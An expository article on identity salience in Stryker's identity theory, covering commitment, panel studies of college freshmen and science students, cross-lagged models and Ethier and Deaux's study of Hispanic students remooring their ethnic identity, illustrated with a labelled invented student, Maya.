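# How Identity Salience Changes After Starting College and Other Major Transitions

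## Identity salience, commitment and why a transition should change them

Identity salience is how likely a person is to invoke a given identity across different situations. The concept belongs to identity theory, a research programme in sociological social psychology that the American sociologist Sheldon Stryker began in 1968. Stryker held that a person's identities are ranked by salience, and that the ranking depends on the relationships each identity supports. Starting college, marrying, taking a first job and retiring all replace some of those relationships, so if Stryker was right, they should also change the ranking.

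Most of this research concerns role identities, which are how people see themselves as holders of roles such as student, daughter or friend. Serpe and Stryker (2011), in *The Symbolic Interactionist Perspective and Identity Theory*, say that a person has a role identity only if others place her in the position and expect certain things of her, and she takes the position and the expectations as her own. Someone who enrols at a university but never thinks of herself as a student has the role without the identity. Identity theorists also study identities based on belonging to a group, such as a church or a softball team, or on a personal quality, such as being artistic.

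### One student, five identities

Maya, a hypothetical first-year student, has just moved to a university several hours from home. She is a daughter, a student, a swimmer, a girlfriend, and one of four friends who went through school together. When she meets someone new, she usually mentions swimming within a few minutes and her family soon after. She mentions her school friends less often and her boyfriend even less, and she rarely describes herself as a student. This order, from most to least salient, is her salience hierarchy.

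Salience is easiest to see where nothing in the situation calls for the identity, since anyone at swimming practice acts as a swimmer. Stets and Serpe, in *Identity Theory*, give the example of a man who is speaking at a professional meeting on a subject unrelated to families and mentions that he has become a grandfather. His grandparent identity is salient because he brings it up when he could easily have left it out.

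In identity theory, commitment means how much a person's relationships depend on having a given identity, rather than the person's resolve. Interactional commitment is the number of these relationships and how often the person acts on them. If Maya gave up swimming, she would lose regular contact with a coach and about thirty club members, most of whom she knows only slightly. Affective commitment is how much the relationships matter emotionally. Maya's identity as a girlfriend depends on one relationship, but losing it would hurt a great deal.

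Stryker took this sense of commitment from William Kornhauser, who had studied the leaders of a radical political movement. Some kept their posts despite clear evidence that the movement could not reach its goals, while others left. As Serpe and Stryker retell it, those who stayed had spouses or friends in the movement, or an income that depended on it. They stayed because leaving would have meant losing those relationships.

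### From relationships to a free afternoon

Drawing on the philosopher and psychologist George Herbert Mead, Stryker began with the premise that society shapes the self and the self shapes social behaviour. No one can test this premise as it stands because its three terms are too broad. Stryker therefore replaced each term with a narrower one that researchers could measure.

Stryker narrowed "social behaviour" to role choice, meaning a decision to meet the expectations of one role when the person could have met those of another. His standard example is two men with a free weekend afternoon, one of whom takes his children to the zoo while the other plays golf with his friends. To explain such differences, Stryker replaced "self" with identity salience and "society" with commitment. In the resulting model, commitment affects salience, and salience affects role choice.

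Suppose the first man's wife, neighbours and closest friends all deal with him largely as the father of small children. Many of his relationships then depend on his being a father, so his commitment to that identity is high. This makes the identity more salient, and he is more likely to act as a father when he has a choice of roles. The second man's closest friendships are at the golf club, so by the same reasoning he is more likely to play golf. The second man need not love his children any less for this to hold. The model applies only if the afternoon is free, because a man who has to work that day isn't choosing between roles.

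The evidence for the model began with a 1978 survey of 328 adults. Those with more religious commitment had a more salient religious identity, and those with a more salient religious identity spent more time in the religious role. Later studies examined other identities. In 1985, for example, Peter Callero found that blood donors with more relationships based on donating had a more salient donor identity. These results fit the chain from commitment to salience to behaviour, but the measures of commitment and behaviour can overlap. Researchers usually measure interactional commitment by asking how often people do things with others connected to the identity, and how much time and money they spend on it. If they then measure role behaviour as time spent in the role, the two measures are nearly the same, and some of the association between them may arise because both count time.

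### Asking about salience and asking about importance

Surveys measure salience indirectly. In the usual method, as Stets and Serpe describe it, respondents imagine meeting several people for the first time, such as a co-worker, a friend and a member of the opposite sex. They then rate how certain they are that they would tell each person about the identity, from "almost certainly would not" to "almost certainly would". The identity counts as highly salient if they are highly certain they would mention it across these meetings.

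The question is hypothetical, and people may not do what they say they would. It suits new students better than most respondents because they introduce themselves to strangers every day. Its weakness on a campus is that everyone there is a student, so Maya has little reason to mention that she is one, even if the role has come to fill much of her life.

Prominence, by contrast, is how important a person says an identity is to her. Some researchers call it psychological centrality. Researchers measure it by asking directly how important the identity is, or by presenting identities in pairs and asking which matters more to how she thinks of herself. The man on the golf course might put fatherhood first on either measure.

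Researchers have long disputed whether the two sorts of question measure different things, and some sociologists use "salience" and "importance" interchangeably. In *Identity Salience and Psychological Centrality*, Stryker and Serpe (1994) asked whether the concepts are equivalent, overlapping or independent. In their data from college freshmen, the two measures were related but largely independent. Both helped explain how people performed their roles, and salience explained more. The academic identity could be salient for these students without being central to them. Stryker and Serpe also raised the possibility that the difference fades once people become aware of how salient an identity is.

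Morris (2013), in *Identity Salience and Identity Importance in Identity Theory*, tried to distinguish salience from importance. Students at a state university and a nearby junior college wrote down their two most important roles, rated each one, and then had to choose between them. Of the 1,049 who strongly agreed that their first role was very important to them, 38.3% chose the second.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks that importance and salience differ. Nearly four in five respondents gave the first role the highest possible rating, and they could rate the second just as high. A student who did so and then picked the second role did not contradict her own ratings. Morris used a chi-square test of independence to confirm the difference, but the test shows that the two answers are associated. Among those who merely agreed that the first role was very important, a majority picked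 the second. A single forced choice is also only a rough measure of a likelihood across many situations.

In the same study, the importance of the first role correlated at only 0.12 with choosing it, but at 0.44 with affective commitment to it. So when a person says an identity matters to her, she may largely mean that the people attached to it matter to her. Morris noted that the definitions make this overlap likely, since Stryker himself described affective commitment in terms of the importance of those people. The number of ties had no detectable relation to the choice, which is hard to reconcile with the findings on blood donors. Morris suspected that the way the survey measured ties was the reason.

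The two measures can change separately during a transition. Maya may stop mentioning her family to new acquaintances while still rating it as important as before. A study that measured only importance would not detect this change.

### Why starting college is a test

When someone's life is settled, the effects of their relationships are hard to separate from the effects of their personal qualities. A woman with many friends at a swimming club may talk about swimming often because of those friends. But she may also be a good swimmer, and her ability could explain both the friendships and the talk. Or she may be outgoing, and would have many friends and much to say in any role.

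A transition helps separate the effects of relationships from those of personal qualities because it changes relationships faster than it changes age, ability or temperament. Ten weeks after leaving home, Maya swims about as well as she did and is as shy or as talkative as ever, but nearly everyone she speaks to on an ordinary day is new. If the order of her identities came mainly from her lasting qualities, it should stay about the same after the move. If it came from her relationships, it should change according to the particular ties she has lost and gained.

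Serpe and Stryker stated the second expectation in a 1987 paper. They wrote that when the nature and level of a person's role relationships change, the content of the self and the salience order of its identities should both change to match over the long run. Content changes when a person gains or drops an identity, or when an identity comes to mean something different to her, while order changes when the same identities change rank.

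Psychologists who study group membership have considered a similar question. Ethier and Deaux (1994) asked what happens to a person's identification with a group when the context that supported it is gone. In earlier work, they had found that the strength of a student's ethnic identity depended on the language spoken at home, the ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood, and the share of friends from the same group. A student who moves away to college immediately leaves that home and neighbourhood, and often many of those friends.

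For Maya, two months into the term, the expectation might work out like this:

| Identity | Ties before the move | Ties two months later | Expected salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | A coach and thirty club members, seen most days | None, as she has not joined a team | Falls |
| Student | Classmates, most of whom also knew her in other ways | Flatmates, a study group and tutors, all met through the university | Rises |
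| Daughter | Parents and a brother, seen daily | The same people, just as close, by weekly telephone call | Unclear |
| Girlfriend | One partner, seen daily | The same partner, at a distance | Unclear |
| Friend | Three school friends, seen daily | The same three by message, and two new friends | Depends on how close the new friends become |

Only the first two rows give a firm prediction. In the rows for daughter and girlfriend, interactional commitment has dropped but affective commitment has not, and the basic model has no rule for weighing the two. If affective commitment matters more, as Morris's results suggest, both identities should keep their place in the salience hierarchy. But those results come from one survey with a doubtful measure of the number of ties.

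The prediction is also hard to test because "over the long haul" could mean a term or several years. Someone who finds no change after ten weeks can say the wait was too short, so the prediction is hard to refute unless researchers fix the interval beforehand. A move to college is also not a strict experiment, because students choose to go and choose their friends there, and the move changes their workload, money and sleep as well as their company. Comparing students who have all made the same move is therefore more informative. Some find a new team or congregation within weeks and others do not, and on Stryker's account the old identity should weaken less in those who do.

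### What a panel study adds

A panel study questions the same people two or more times, and each round is called a wave. Stets and Serpe consider panel data expensive, slow to collect and scarce, and identity researchers have relied heavily on one-time surveys instead.

A single survey can show that people with more ties to an identity also find it more salient, but not which came first. Maya's swimming friends may have made swimming salient to her, or she may have talked about swimming to everyone she met and made friends with swimmers as a result. With two waves, a researcher can take students who gave the same salience answers in September and check whether those who had more swimming ties in September gave higher answers in December. The researcher then runs the reverse comparison, from September salience to December ties, and sees which effect is larger. In a 1987 analysis of first-semester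 students, Serpe found that commitment and salience influenced each other, and that the effect of commitment on salience was stronger.

Questioning the same students repeatedly also lets researchers compare each student with her own earlier answers, so whatever has stayed constant in her doesn't affect the result, and it reveals individual changes that averages hide. If the daughter identity becomes more salient for half the students and less salient for the other half, the average stays the same, and surveys of two different samples would show no change.

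Panel studies also have weaknesses. The first wave must come before the move or very soon after it, or the baseline will already include part of the change. Students who leave college tend to leave the study too, and they may be the ones most drawn back to their old relationships. Asking students three times in a term how readily they mention their family could also make them aware of something they had never noticed. If Stryker and Serpe's suggestion about awareness is right, that alone might bring their answers about salience and importance closer together.

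Researchers have asked a similar question about language models, which can take on a persona, a character with recognisable traits and ways of speaking. A long conversation changes only the model's context, the text it reads when it replies, whereas fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights and so its behaviour in every later conversation. Either might move a model away from its original persona, much as new company might reorder a student's identities. However, a model has no friends or family to lose, and the similarity may end there.

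## How new relationships raise the salience of an identity

After their 1978 survey of religious identity, Serpe and Stryker studied people whose relationships were changing. They questioned 320 college freshmen three times during their first semester. The questionnaires covered six identities: student, athletic or recreational, extracurricular, personal involvements, dating and family. Freshmen often gain relationships in some of these areas while losing them in others, so the researchers could see whether an identity's salience changed along with the relationships attached to it.

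Serpe's 1987 finding that commitment affects salience more than salience affects commitment came from this panel. Serpe and Stryker's later summary gives no coefficients, so we can't tell from it whether the effect of commitment was slightly larger than the reverse effect or several times larger, or whether it differed between, say, dating and sport.

The freshman data also changed how researchers measured commitment. Early work in identity theory had treated it as a single variable. Serpe analysed the students' answers and found that the questions fell into two related but fairly independent clusters, each with its own effect on salience. Researchers then labelled them interactional and affective commitment.

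All three rounds took place after the semester had begun, so the first answers already reflected the students' first days or weeks on campus. The panel is therefore better evidence of how students' ties early in the semester affect salience later on than of how leaving home affected it.

### Estimating effects in both directions

A cross-lagged panel model estimates how well earlier ties predict later salience and how well earlier salience predicts later ties. It has one equation for later salience and one for later ties, and both include the earlier values of salience and ties. With a third wave of data, researchers can check whether the same effects appear over a second interval.

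An invented example shows how such effects play out. Let S be how far the salience of an identity stands above a student's usual level, and C how far her commitment to it does. From one wave to the next, they change as follows:

S(next) = 0.7S + 0.2C

C(next) = 0.6C + 0.1S

Commitment and salience each partly carry over and partly fade. The effect of commitment on salience, 0.2, is twice the effect of salience on commitment, 0.1. Serpe also found that commitment had the larger effect, but these numbers do not match any he published.

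Suppose Maya goes on a climbing trip in her first week and comes back with a dozen new acquaintances who know her only as a climber. Her commitment to the climber identity is now 1, and its salience is still 0. If she does nothing to keep up these ties, both values change as the equations describe. If the group instead meets every week and her commitment stays at 1, salience changes differently.

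| Wave | Commitment after a single trip | Salience after a single trip | Salience with weekly meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

After the single trip, salience keeps rising for a while even though the ties are already weakening. It peaks when commitment has fallen to 0.38, then fades. With weekly meetings, salience climbs towards 0.67, where the 0.2 it gains from commitment at each wave equals the 30% it loses. The identity stays salient only because the ties continue. If this account is right, an orientation week full of introductions should raise an identity's salience less in the long run than a small group that keeps meeting.

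The feedback from salience to commitment has little effect here. If Maya had arrived with a very salient climbing identity and no ties (S = 1, C = 0), her commitment would never have risen above 0.13. Her enthusiasm would have brought her a few climbing friends, but too few to stop the identity from fading. Larger coefficients would change this, so it matters that the sizes are missing from Serpe's result.

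### Thinking about a role between meetings

Serpe found that relationships were only one influence on salience in the freshman panel. In *The cerebral self* (1991), he argued that identity theory should include cognitive activity, by which he meant thinking and planning about what one does in a role. Stryker's basic model left this activity out and linked relationships directly to salience. Psychologists working on social cognition already held that the way people think about themselves helps determine what they do.

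Affective commitment again raised salience in Serpe's analysis. Students who spent more time thinking about and planning what they would do in a role also had a more salient identity. This finding fits two explanations. Relationships may raise salience partly by giving students something to plan. Maya's climbing group meets for two hours, but she may spend much of the week deciding which route to try and whom to ask for a lift. If the meetings prompt this planning, it should stop soon after they do. Alternatively, planning may support an identity by itself, so a swimmer who hasn't found a team could keep that identity salient by working out a training schedule.

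The importance of Serpe's finding also depends on how salience is defined. *How Often Do You Think About Your Relationship With Nature?* measures the salience of an environmental identity by how often people think about it. If salience means this, Serpe's finding is nearly true by definition. The finding is more informative if salience means readiness to bring up an identity with other people, as it did for Stryker. Even then, a student who has been planning a climb all day will probably find it easier to imagine mentioning climbing. The environmental study's data could not show whether a stronger identity comes to mind more often, or whether an identity grows stronger because it keeps coming to mind.

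### Joining and leaving a science programme

A larger panel, which began in 2005, follows 1,365 science students at 48 American universities. Many of them belonged to federally funded training programmes that aim to keep minority students in science. The programmes differ in what they offer, but all put students in regular contact with other science students and require them to keep a science major. Because students join and leave the programmes during their degrees, researchers can compare those whose ties to other scientists are growing with those whose ties are not.

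Some earlier evidence suggested that such immediate settings matter more than a person's broad position in society. In a survey of 2,845 adults in southern California, Stryker and colleagues found that education, income, age, gender and ethnicity affected commitment only weakly. They found a strong effect from overlap between a person's sets of relationships, meaning how far the same people appeared in several of them. Serpe and Stryker suggest that overlap may build trust. A training programme creates such overlap, since a student's classmates may also be her laboratory partners and the people she eats with.

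Serpe and Stryker summarise the first analysis of the science panel, by Merolla and colleagues. Over three years, students with a highly salient scientist identity kept their intention to become working scientists, even after the researchers controlled for mentoring, funding and research experience. Frequent contact with other students who had strong scientist identities kept the identity salient.

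The researchers then examined the steps more closely in 892 of the students, using four surveys between autumn 2007 and spring 2009. In the first three surveys, students answered the usual salience questions on a scale from 0 to 10, here about mentioning their wish to be a scientist. In the second, they also reported how close they felt to other science students, how much they would miss them, and how much time and money they spent with them.

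Students who joined a programme between the first two surveys were more committed to other science students than those who had never been in one (standardised coefficient 0.46). The coefficient was 0.22 for students who stayed in a programme throughout. Students who had left did not differ detectably from those who had never joined. This fits the idea that commitment depends on continuing contact, although the leavers may have been less attached to their fellow students to begin with.

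Commitment at the second survey in turn predicted salience at the third (coefficient 0.14). Among students whose science identities were equally salient in the spring, those with commitment one standard deviation higher had, on average, salience 0.14 standard deviations higher by the autumn. The effect is modest, but it is direct evidence for the step from ties to salience because the researchers held earlier salience constant.

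However, most of the link between joining a programme and later salience did not pass through commitment. The indirect effect through commitment was about 0.06 (0.46 × 0.14), while the direct effect of joining was 0.36, so the measured ties account for only about 15% of the total. The rest may come from other things a programme provides, such as laboratory work to plan or a simple way to tell strangers what one does. It may also arise because some students joined when they were already becoming more serious about science.

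The reverse path, from salience at the first survey to commitment at the second, had a coefficient of 0.23, compared with 0.14 for commitment's effect on salience. The two aren't directly comparable because the researchers had no measure of commitment from the first survey and so couldn't compare students who had started with the same ties. Some of the 0.23 probably reflects friendships that students with salient science identities already had. The science panel therefore supports both paths as plausible but doesn't show which is stronger, even though its coefficients appear to reverse Serpe's 1987 result.

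The study also provides little evidence about ability as a rival explanation. Grades did not predict salience, but more than half of the students had averages between 3.4 and 4.0, which left little variation to test. Unlike the freshman panel, this sample was only 12% freshmen at the first of the four surveys, so most of the new ties came well after the move to college. Because the researchers measured only the science identity, they could not tell whether it had overtaken any other.

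Three waves of data from the science panel also strongly favoured an order in which prominence, the importance a person says an identity has for her, comes before salience. The researchers allowed that the strength of the link may vary between identities. Markowski and Serpe (2021) describe such variation in *Prominence–Salience Combinations and Self-Esteem*, with people's answers on the two measures sometimes matching closely and sometimes not.

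If prominence does come first, Stryker's chain may lack a step. New climbing friends might make climbing important to Maya, and only later would she start bringing it up with strangers. Morris's finding that importance went with affective commitment would fit this sequence. The freshman panel fits it less well, because Stryker and Serpe found that the academic identity could be salient without being central, and importance cannot explain salience in those cases. Frequent contact may be enough to make an identity salient when the role fills most of the day.

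### Students choose their friends

People choose whether to join a programme or a climbing group, and whether to stay in touch with the people in it. *Pathways of Peer Influence on Major Choice* (Rubineau, Noh and colleagues, 2023) explains why this makes the influence of friends hard to measure. Suppose Maya makes friends with climbers in September and talks about climbing more in December. She may have sought them out because her interest was already growing. Controlling for how salient climbing was in September does not rule this out, because two students can give the same answer in September while one is becoming keener and the other is losing interest.

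Friends also influence each other at the same time, so it is hard to tell whose enthusiasm changed whose. They share surroundings too, so if the university opens a climbing wall, everyone in the group may talk about climbing more. This will look like mutual influence even if each of them would have reacted to the wall separately.

Researchers often avoid the first of these difficulties by studying people who did not choose each other, such as roommates assigned by a university. An experiment at the US Air Force Academy shows the limits of this approach. Scott Carrell and colleagues had found that cadets did better academically when assigned to squads with stronger students, and that weaker cadets gained most. They then created squads that combined many weak cadets with many strong ones. The weak cadets did worse than expected. According to the experimenters, these cadets had often formed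 ties with one another and avoided the strong cadets.

The same could happen with salience. A university can put a student on a corridor full of swimmers, but it can't make her befriend them, and commitment in Stryker's sense consists of relationships that depend on the identity. Random assignment would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of living near swimmers, which may differ considerably from the effect of having friends who swim.

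Rubineau and colleagues therefore studied friends whom students had chosen. They followed 1,260 scholarship holders at 14 universities and asked them each autumn to name their close friends, their study partners, and the people they spent time with, thought highly of or had difficulties with. To see whether these peers influenced a student's choice of major, the researchers used the occupations of the peers' parents. If a friend's mother was an engineer, she had become one before the friendship began, so neither the student nor a shared dormitory could have influenced her occupation.

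They then repeated the analysis with the waves in reverse order. If friends influence a student, she should become more like them over time, and therefore less like them in the reversed data. If a fixed quality leads her to choose similar friends, the association should be the same in either direction. The check can therefore show when apparent influence comes from lasting similarity. It cannot rule out selection that develops over time, as when a student drifts towards engineering and makes engineering friends as she does.

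The people students simply spent time with had a consistent influence on their choice of major, while close friends, study partners and admired peers did not. If salience worked the same way, interactional commitment would matter more than affective commitment, contrary to what Morris found. But choosing a major is a different outcome, because a student can learn what engineers do from people she happens to eat with, and this may change her plans without making her more ready to describe herself as an engineer. No one appears to have applied the reversed analysis to salience, although it would suit a panel that recorded each student's friends by name.

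### Lasting differences between students

A cross-lagged model can produce effects in both directions even without any influence among friends. In another invented case, some students are more outgoing than others, and this never changes. Outgoing students have more ties and are readier to mention any of their identities, but ties and salience do not affect each other. Both ties and salience also vary at random from wave to wave. Outgoingness has a variance of 1, the random part of commitment has a variance of 0.5, and the random part of salience has a variance of 2.

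With these numbers, an ordinary cross-lagged model gives a standardised coefficient of 0.40 from commitment to later salience and 0.20 from salience to later commitment. Both effects are spurious. A single salience answer is a poor guide to how outgoing a student is, so her earlier commitment helps predict her later salience. The reverse coefficient is smaller because commitment varies less at random and is a fairly good guide by itself. This is the pattern Serpe reported in 1987.

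His result may not have arisen that way, but the pattern alone can't rule it out. Random variation in salience is plausible because the usual questions ask students to predict what they would say to people they have never met. Asking several such questions and estimating their shared component, as the researchers on the science panel did, reduces the error from any single question. It does not remove real changes in salience, such as those during a bad week when a student doesn't want to talk about anything.

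Some evidence suggests that people differ lastingly in how salient an identity is to them. *Chronic and contextual identity salience* (2024) introduced a questionnaire that separates how salient an identity generally is to a person from how salient it is in particular settings. When 318 people took it twice, their scores were strongly consistent. The study of environmental identity also found salience fairly stable over several weeks. Both studies concern identities other than student roles, and neither followed people through a move. Still, their results suggest that a good part of the salience a survey measures in any one week was already present before that week.

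The usual remedy is a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which estimates each person's average commitment and salience across all the waves and then examines departures from those averages. For Maya, the model tests whether her salience is higher than her average after a period in which she had more ties than her average. In the invented case of the outgoing students, the model should find no effect in either direction, because outgoingness would be part of each student's average.

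The choice of model can change the conclusions drawn from the same data. *Direction of associations between personality traits and educational identity processes* followed 618 Japanese adolescents over four yearly waves, beginning when they were 13. In the ordinary model, traits including neuroticism and conscientiousness predicted how the adolescents approached their educational identity, and reconsidering their commitments predicted those two traits. In the random-intercept model, the effects within individuals were between commitment and agreeableness, which predicted each other. Commitment in this study means attachment to an educational choice, so the findings themselves do not apply to Stryker's theory.

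The random-intercept model dates from 2015, long after the freshman papers, and no study of commitment and salience in Stryker's sense appears to have used it. The analysis of 892 science students could not have used it to separate the effect of commitment on salience from the reverse effect, because it included commitment from only one survey. The freshman panel has three waves, the minimum the model requires, so a reanalysis might be possible if the data survive, but with 320 students the estimates would be imprecise. The model would also correct only for differences between students that stay constant. It would not correct for a student becoming more outgoing during the semester, which could lead her both to gain friends and to talk more about herself.

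The size of a lagged effect also depends on the gap between waves, a separate problem that a longer panel would help with. In the climbing example, the effect of commitment on salience is 0.20 over one interval, 0.26 over two and 0.23 over four, although the underlying process never changes. Serpe's waves all fell within one semester, while those in the science panel were about half a year apart, so a difference between the two studies' coefficients would be hard to interpret even if Serpe's were available.

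A single semester may also be too short to tell lasting change from temporary change. Three surveys correspond to waves 0, 1 and 2 of the climbing example. At wave 2, salience is 0.26 after the single trip and 0.34 with weekly meetings, a difference that a survey of a few hundred students could easily miss. By wave 10, salience is 0.07 after the single trip and 0.65 with weekly meetings.

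## How people keep an identity when its old supports are gone

Many people who move across a country still think of themselves as swimmers or churchgoers years later, although on Stryker's account an identity should fade once the relationships behind it end. They often look for replacements for the lost supports. A student who swam at home finds out when the university pool opens, and one who went to church tries the nearest congregation.

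Several theories explain why people do this. The sociologist Manford Kuhn held that everyone has a core self, a set of stable meanings that keeps behaviour fairly predictable across settings. The psychologist William Swann argued in 1983 that people create social situations that support how they already see themselves. Peter Burke's identity control theory, which shares its origins with Stryker's, describes the self as a system that, like a thermostat, restores its balance when outside events upset it. Stryker put more weight on society, arguing that habit and other people's expectations lead people to reproduce familiar relationships, even in a new place.

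These theories differ on what keeps an identity going. If a core self is enough, Maya could remain a swimmer for years without a team, whereas Stryker's theory predicts that she will remain one only if she finds people to swim with.

### Rebuilding familiar relationships

In a 1987 paper, Serpe and Stryker used the freshman panel to examine how far students had re-established the relationships they had before college. Students who succeeded kept the same identity structure. To the extent that students failed, the identities that had depended on those relationships became less salient. This decline favours Stryker's view over Kuhn's, at least for the six identities in the survey.

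The result also means that a stable salience hierarchy after a move can be consistent with identity theory. If Maya loses thirty acquaintances by moving but gains perhaps twenty by joining the university swimming team in her first week, the theory predicts little change in how readily she mentions swimming. A stable hierarchy would count against the theory only among students who had not replaced their old ties, so researchers have to measure relationships as well as identities.

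The direction of cause is less certain, because a student who is already losing interest in swimming may not look for a team. A better test would compare equally keen swimmers at universities with and without a team, since those without one would not have lost their ties through lack of interest.

Maya can find another coach on campus, but some relationships, such as hers with her mother, have no replacement there. In 1993, Serpe and Stryker used the freshman panel again to study students whose family identity was highly salient but who could rarely act on it because they were far from home and short of time. Students with strong family ties before college were much more likely to form new relationships that were close in the way their family relationships had been.

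The students in that analysis formed the same kind of relationship they had before, but in a new role. With a new best friend, Maya may have the closeness she had at home, but she has it as a friend rather than as a daughter. The finding therefore helps explain which new identities become salient in students from close families, but it doesn't show that their family identity survived the move.

Students who are close to their parents may simply be warm and trusting with everyone, and would have made close friends whether or not they had left home. A comparison with students who lived at home during college would help to settle this, because those students should be just as warm on average but would have no lost closeness to replace.

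### Moving an identity to new supports

A student remains Mexican-American wherever she lives, and she doesn't need a coach or team-mates to be one. But moving takes her away from the home and neighbourhood that supported her ethnic identity. According to Ethier and Deaux, in *Negotiating Social Identity When Contexts Change*, she then has to remoor the identity, which means attaching it to new people and activities in place of the old ones.

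Ethier and Deaux hypothesized that the student builds new supports for the identity on campus and, in doing so, detaches it from its supports at home. The detachment is more surprising, since new supports could simply add to the old ones. They also expected remooring to strengthen the identity, because people who put effort into a group tend to become more committed to it.

Researchers telephoned 65 Hispanic first-year students at two Ivy League universities where most students were non-Hispanic white. Forty-five came to a first interview in late November or early December, 39 returned in February, and 36 completed all three interviews, the last in May. Twenty-seven of the original 45 described themselves as Mexican-American, 17 as Puerto Rican, and one was of Spanish descent.

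Students rated four statements about identification, such as "Being Hispanic is an important part of my self-image". At the first interview they also answered six questions about their cultural background, including where their parents were born, what language the family spoke, and how many of their neighbours and school friends were Hispanic. At the later interviews they reported how much they took part in Hispanic activities on campus and what share of their current friends were Hispanic.

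| | Nov–Dec | February | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean identification | 19.5 | 20.4 | 19.3 |
| Correlation of ethnic identity with cultural background | 0.42 | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Correlation with the importance of being a son or daughter | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Correlation with Hispanic activities on campus | Not asked | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Average identification hardly changed. Individual students' scores were also stable, with a correlation of 0.82 between the first and last interviews. Researchers who asked only about identification would have concluded that the move to college made no difference.

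However, the correlates of strong ethnic identity changed over the year. In late autumn, the students with the strongest ethnic identity tended to be those from the most Hispanic homes and neighbourhoods. By May, strength of identity was only weakly correlated with background and much more strongly with involvement on campus. The link between ethnic identity and identity as a son or daughter lasted longer than the link with the neighbourhood, and was still present in February. Perhaps family ties survive a move better because students can still phone their parents after they leave the neighbourhood.

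With so few students, the drop from 0.42 to 0.19 could be partly chance. A correlation of 0.19 among 36 people is compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.49. The evidence for a drop is somewhat stronger than that range suggests, because the same students answered each time. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, the drop is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Whether it passes depends on whether 0.42 refers to the identification scale or to a separate rating of importance, which the wording leaves unclear.

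A correlation can also fall because a new influence has appeared, even if the old one is just as strong. That would normally spread the scores out, as differences in campus life added to differences in background. Here their standard deviation fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.5. If all the figures refer to the same scale, a background one standard deviation stronger went with about 2.7 more points of identification in the autumn and about 1 more in May. This supports Ethier and Deaux's claim that the campus replaced the old supports rather than adding to them. But the claim is about differences between students, and a student whose identification no longer depended on her neighbourhood might still have said that it came from there.

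What the students meant by being Hispanic also changed. When asked what they associated with the identity, 63% mentioned background, such as language or family, at the first interview, 71% at the second, and 48% in May. Negative feelings such as resentment or doubt fell from 45% to 13%, then rose to 26%. So the identity kept its strength while some of its content changed, as one would expect if it had new supports.

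An identity can keep its strength and still become less important relative to others. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the importance of being Hispanic at 4.4 in the autumn and 4.6 in May, while their rating of being a friend rose from 5.3 to 6.0.

### Involvement and threat

Ethier and Deaux concluded that students had followed two different paths, even though the averages were stable. Students with a strong cultural background tended to join Hispanic activities on campus (correlation 0.41). Those who were more involved then identified more strongly during the second semester. Involvement alone explained 30% of the variation in how identification changed between February and May.

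Students with a weaker background joined in less and felt more threat to their ethnic identity (the correlation between background and threat was −0.39). The questions about threat included whether students could talk to their friends at college about their family or culture. Students who felt more threat in the autumn later had lower collective self-esteem, meaning they were less glad to be Hispanic. Those with low collective self-esteem in February identified less strongly as Hispanic by May, especially if their background was weak.

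The psychologist Henri Tajfel predicted that people will leave a group that makes them feel bad about themselves. The students on this second path could not leave their ethnic group, but they seem to have let it matter less to them instead. Ethier and Deaux suggest that some resented that the university classed them as Hispanic when they hardly thought of themselves that way. They may also have felt unwelcome among Hispanic students who spoke better Spanish. In Stryker's terms, other people had placed them in a position whose expectations they had not adopted.

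Most students felt little threat, with an average score of about 12 or 13 on a scale from 6 to 42, so few can have gone far along this path. Answers to the four questions on collective self-esteem were also only moderately consistent with each other, which makes changes in that score hard to interpret in such a small group.

Several printed coefficients have the opposite sign from what Ethier and Deaux describe in the text. For example, they state that more campus involvement led to stronger identification, but the coefficient for its effect on the change in identification is −0.65. The directions given above follow their written descriptions. Subtracting each later score from the earlier one would explain the signs of all the main coefficients, because an increase would then be a negative number, but Ethier and Deaux don't say whether they did this.

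The first step of the involvement path has a different problem. Ethier and Deaux also state that students with stronger Hispanic backgrounds gained identification between autumn and February. If so, background should have predicted identification better in February than in autumn, because the students from the most Hispanic homes would have pulled ahead, but it predicted identification less well. The published correlations imply that background should have had almost no effect on the change in identification after allowing for each student's starting level. Some of the discrepancy may come from the students who dropped out, or from uncertainty over which scale the first correlation used.

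The students' scores were closer together at the end of the year than at the start, whereas they should have spread further apart if strong identities had grown stronger and weak ones weaker. The evidence for remooring is therefore better than the evidence that students split into two groups. The evidence that campus involvement had an effect after February is also better, since involvement correlated more strongly with identification in May than it had before.

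The first interview took place about three months after the students arrived, so it was not a true baseline and could have missed earlier changes. The invented equations for Maya's climbing, in which salience fades unless ties renew it, can illustrate the problem. Suppose the salience of Maya's swimmer identity is 0.67 when she leaves home, and she finds a team only after two waves. Salience falls to 0.47 and then 0.33, then recovers to 0.43, 0.50 and 0.55. A researcher who first interviewed her at the fourth wave would record a slight rise but miss the earlier drop by half. Some of the 45 students may likewise have finished most of their remooring before their first interview.

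Ethier and Deaux also measured how much being Hispanic mattered to the students, which is closer to prominence than to salience in Stryker's sense. Psychologists who study groups use "salience" to mean something else, which is how much a situation brings a group membership to mind. Ethier and Deaux considered that a mostly Anglo campus might make being Hispanic equally salient in this sense for every Hispanic student, or more salient for those who had come from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods and noticed the contrast. They thought their results fitted the contrast explanation better, because only students with strong backgrounds appeared to gain identification. But their own correlations do not support that finding, and they had no direct measure of salience to check it against.

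### Keeping old groups and gaining new ones

Remooring concerns one identity. In 2009 Jolanda Jetten, Aarti Iyer and colleagues proposed a broader account, the Social Identity Model of Identity Change, which considers all the groups a person belongs to and predicts how well she will cope with a transition. In this model, a social identity is the part of a person's view of herself that comes from belonging to a group.

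According to the model, someone who belongs to many groups before a change is less likely to lose them all and has more people to turn to. After the change, she can protect herself by keeping some of her old groups, which lets her feel that she is still the same person, or by joining new ones, which give her new support and a new sense of who she is. The model also considers compatibility, meaning whether the new identity fits with the old ones. For example, it is easier to take on the identity of a student if one's family and friends see that as natural.

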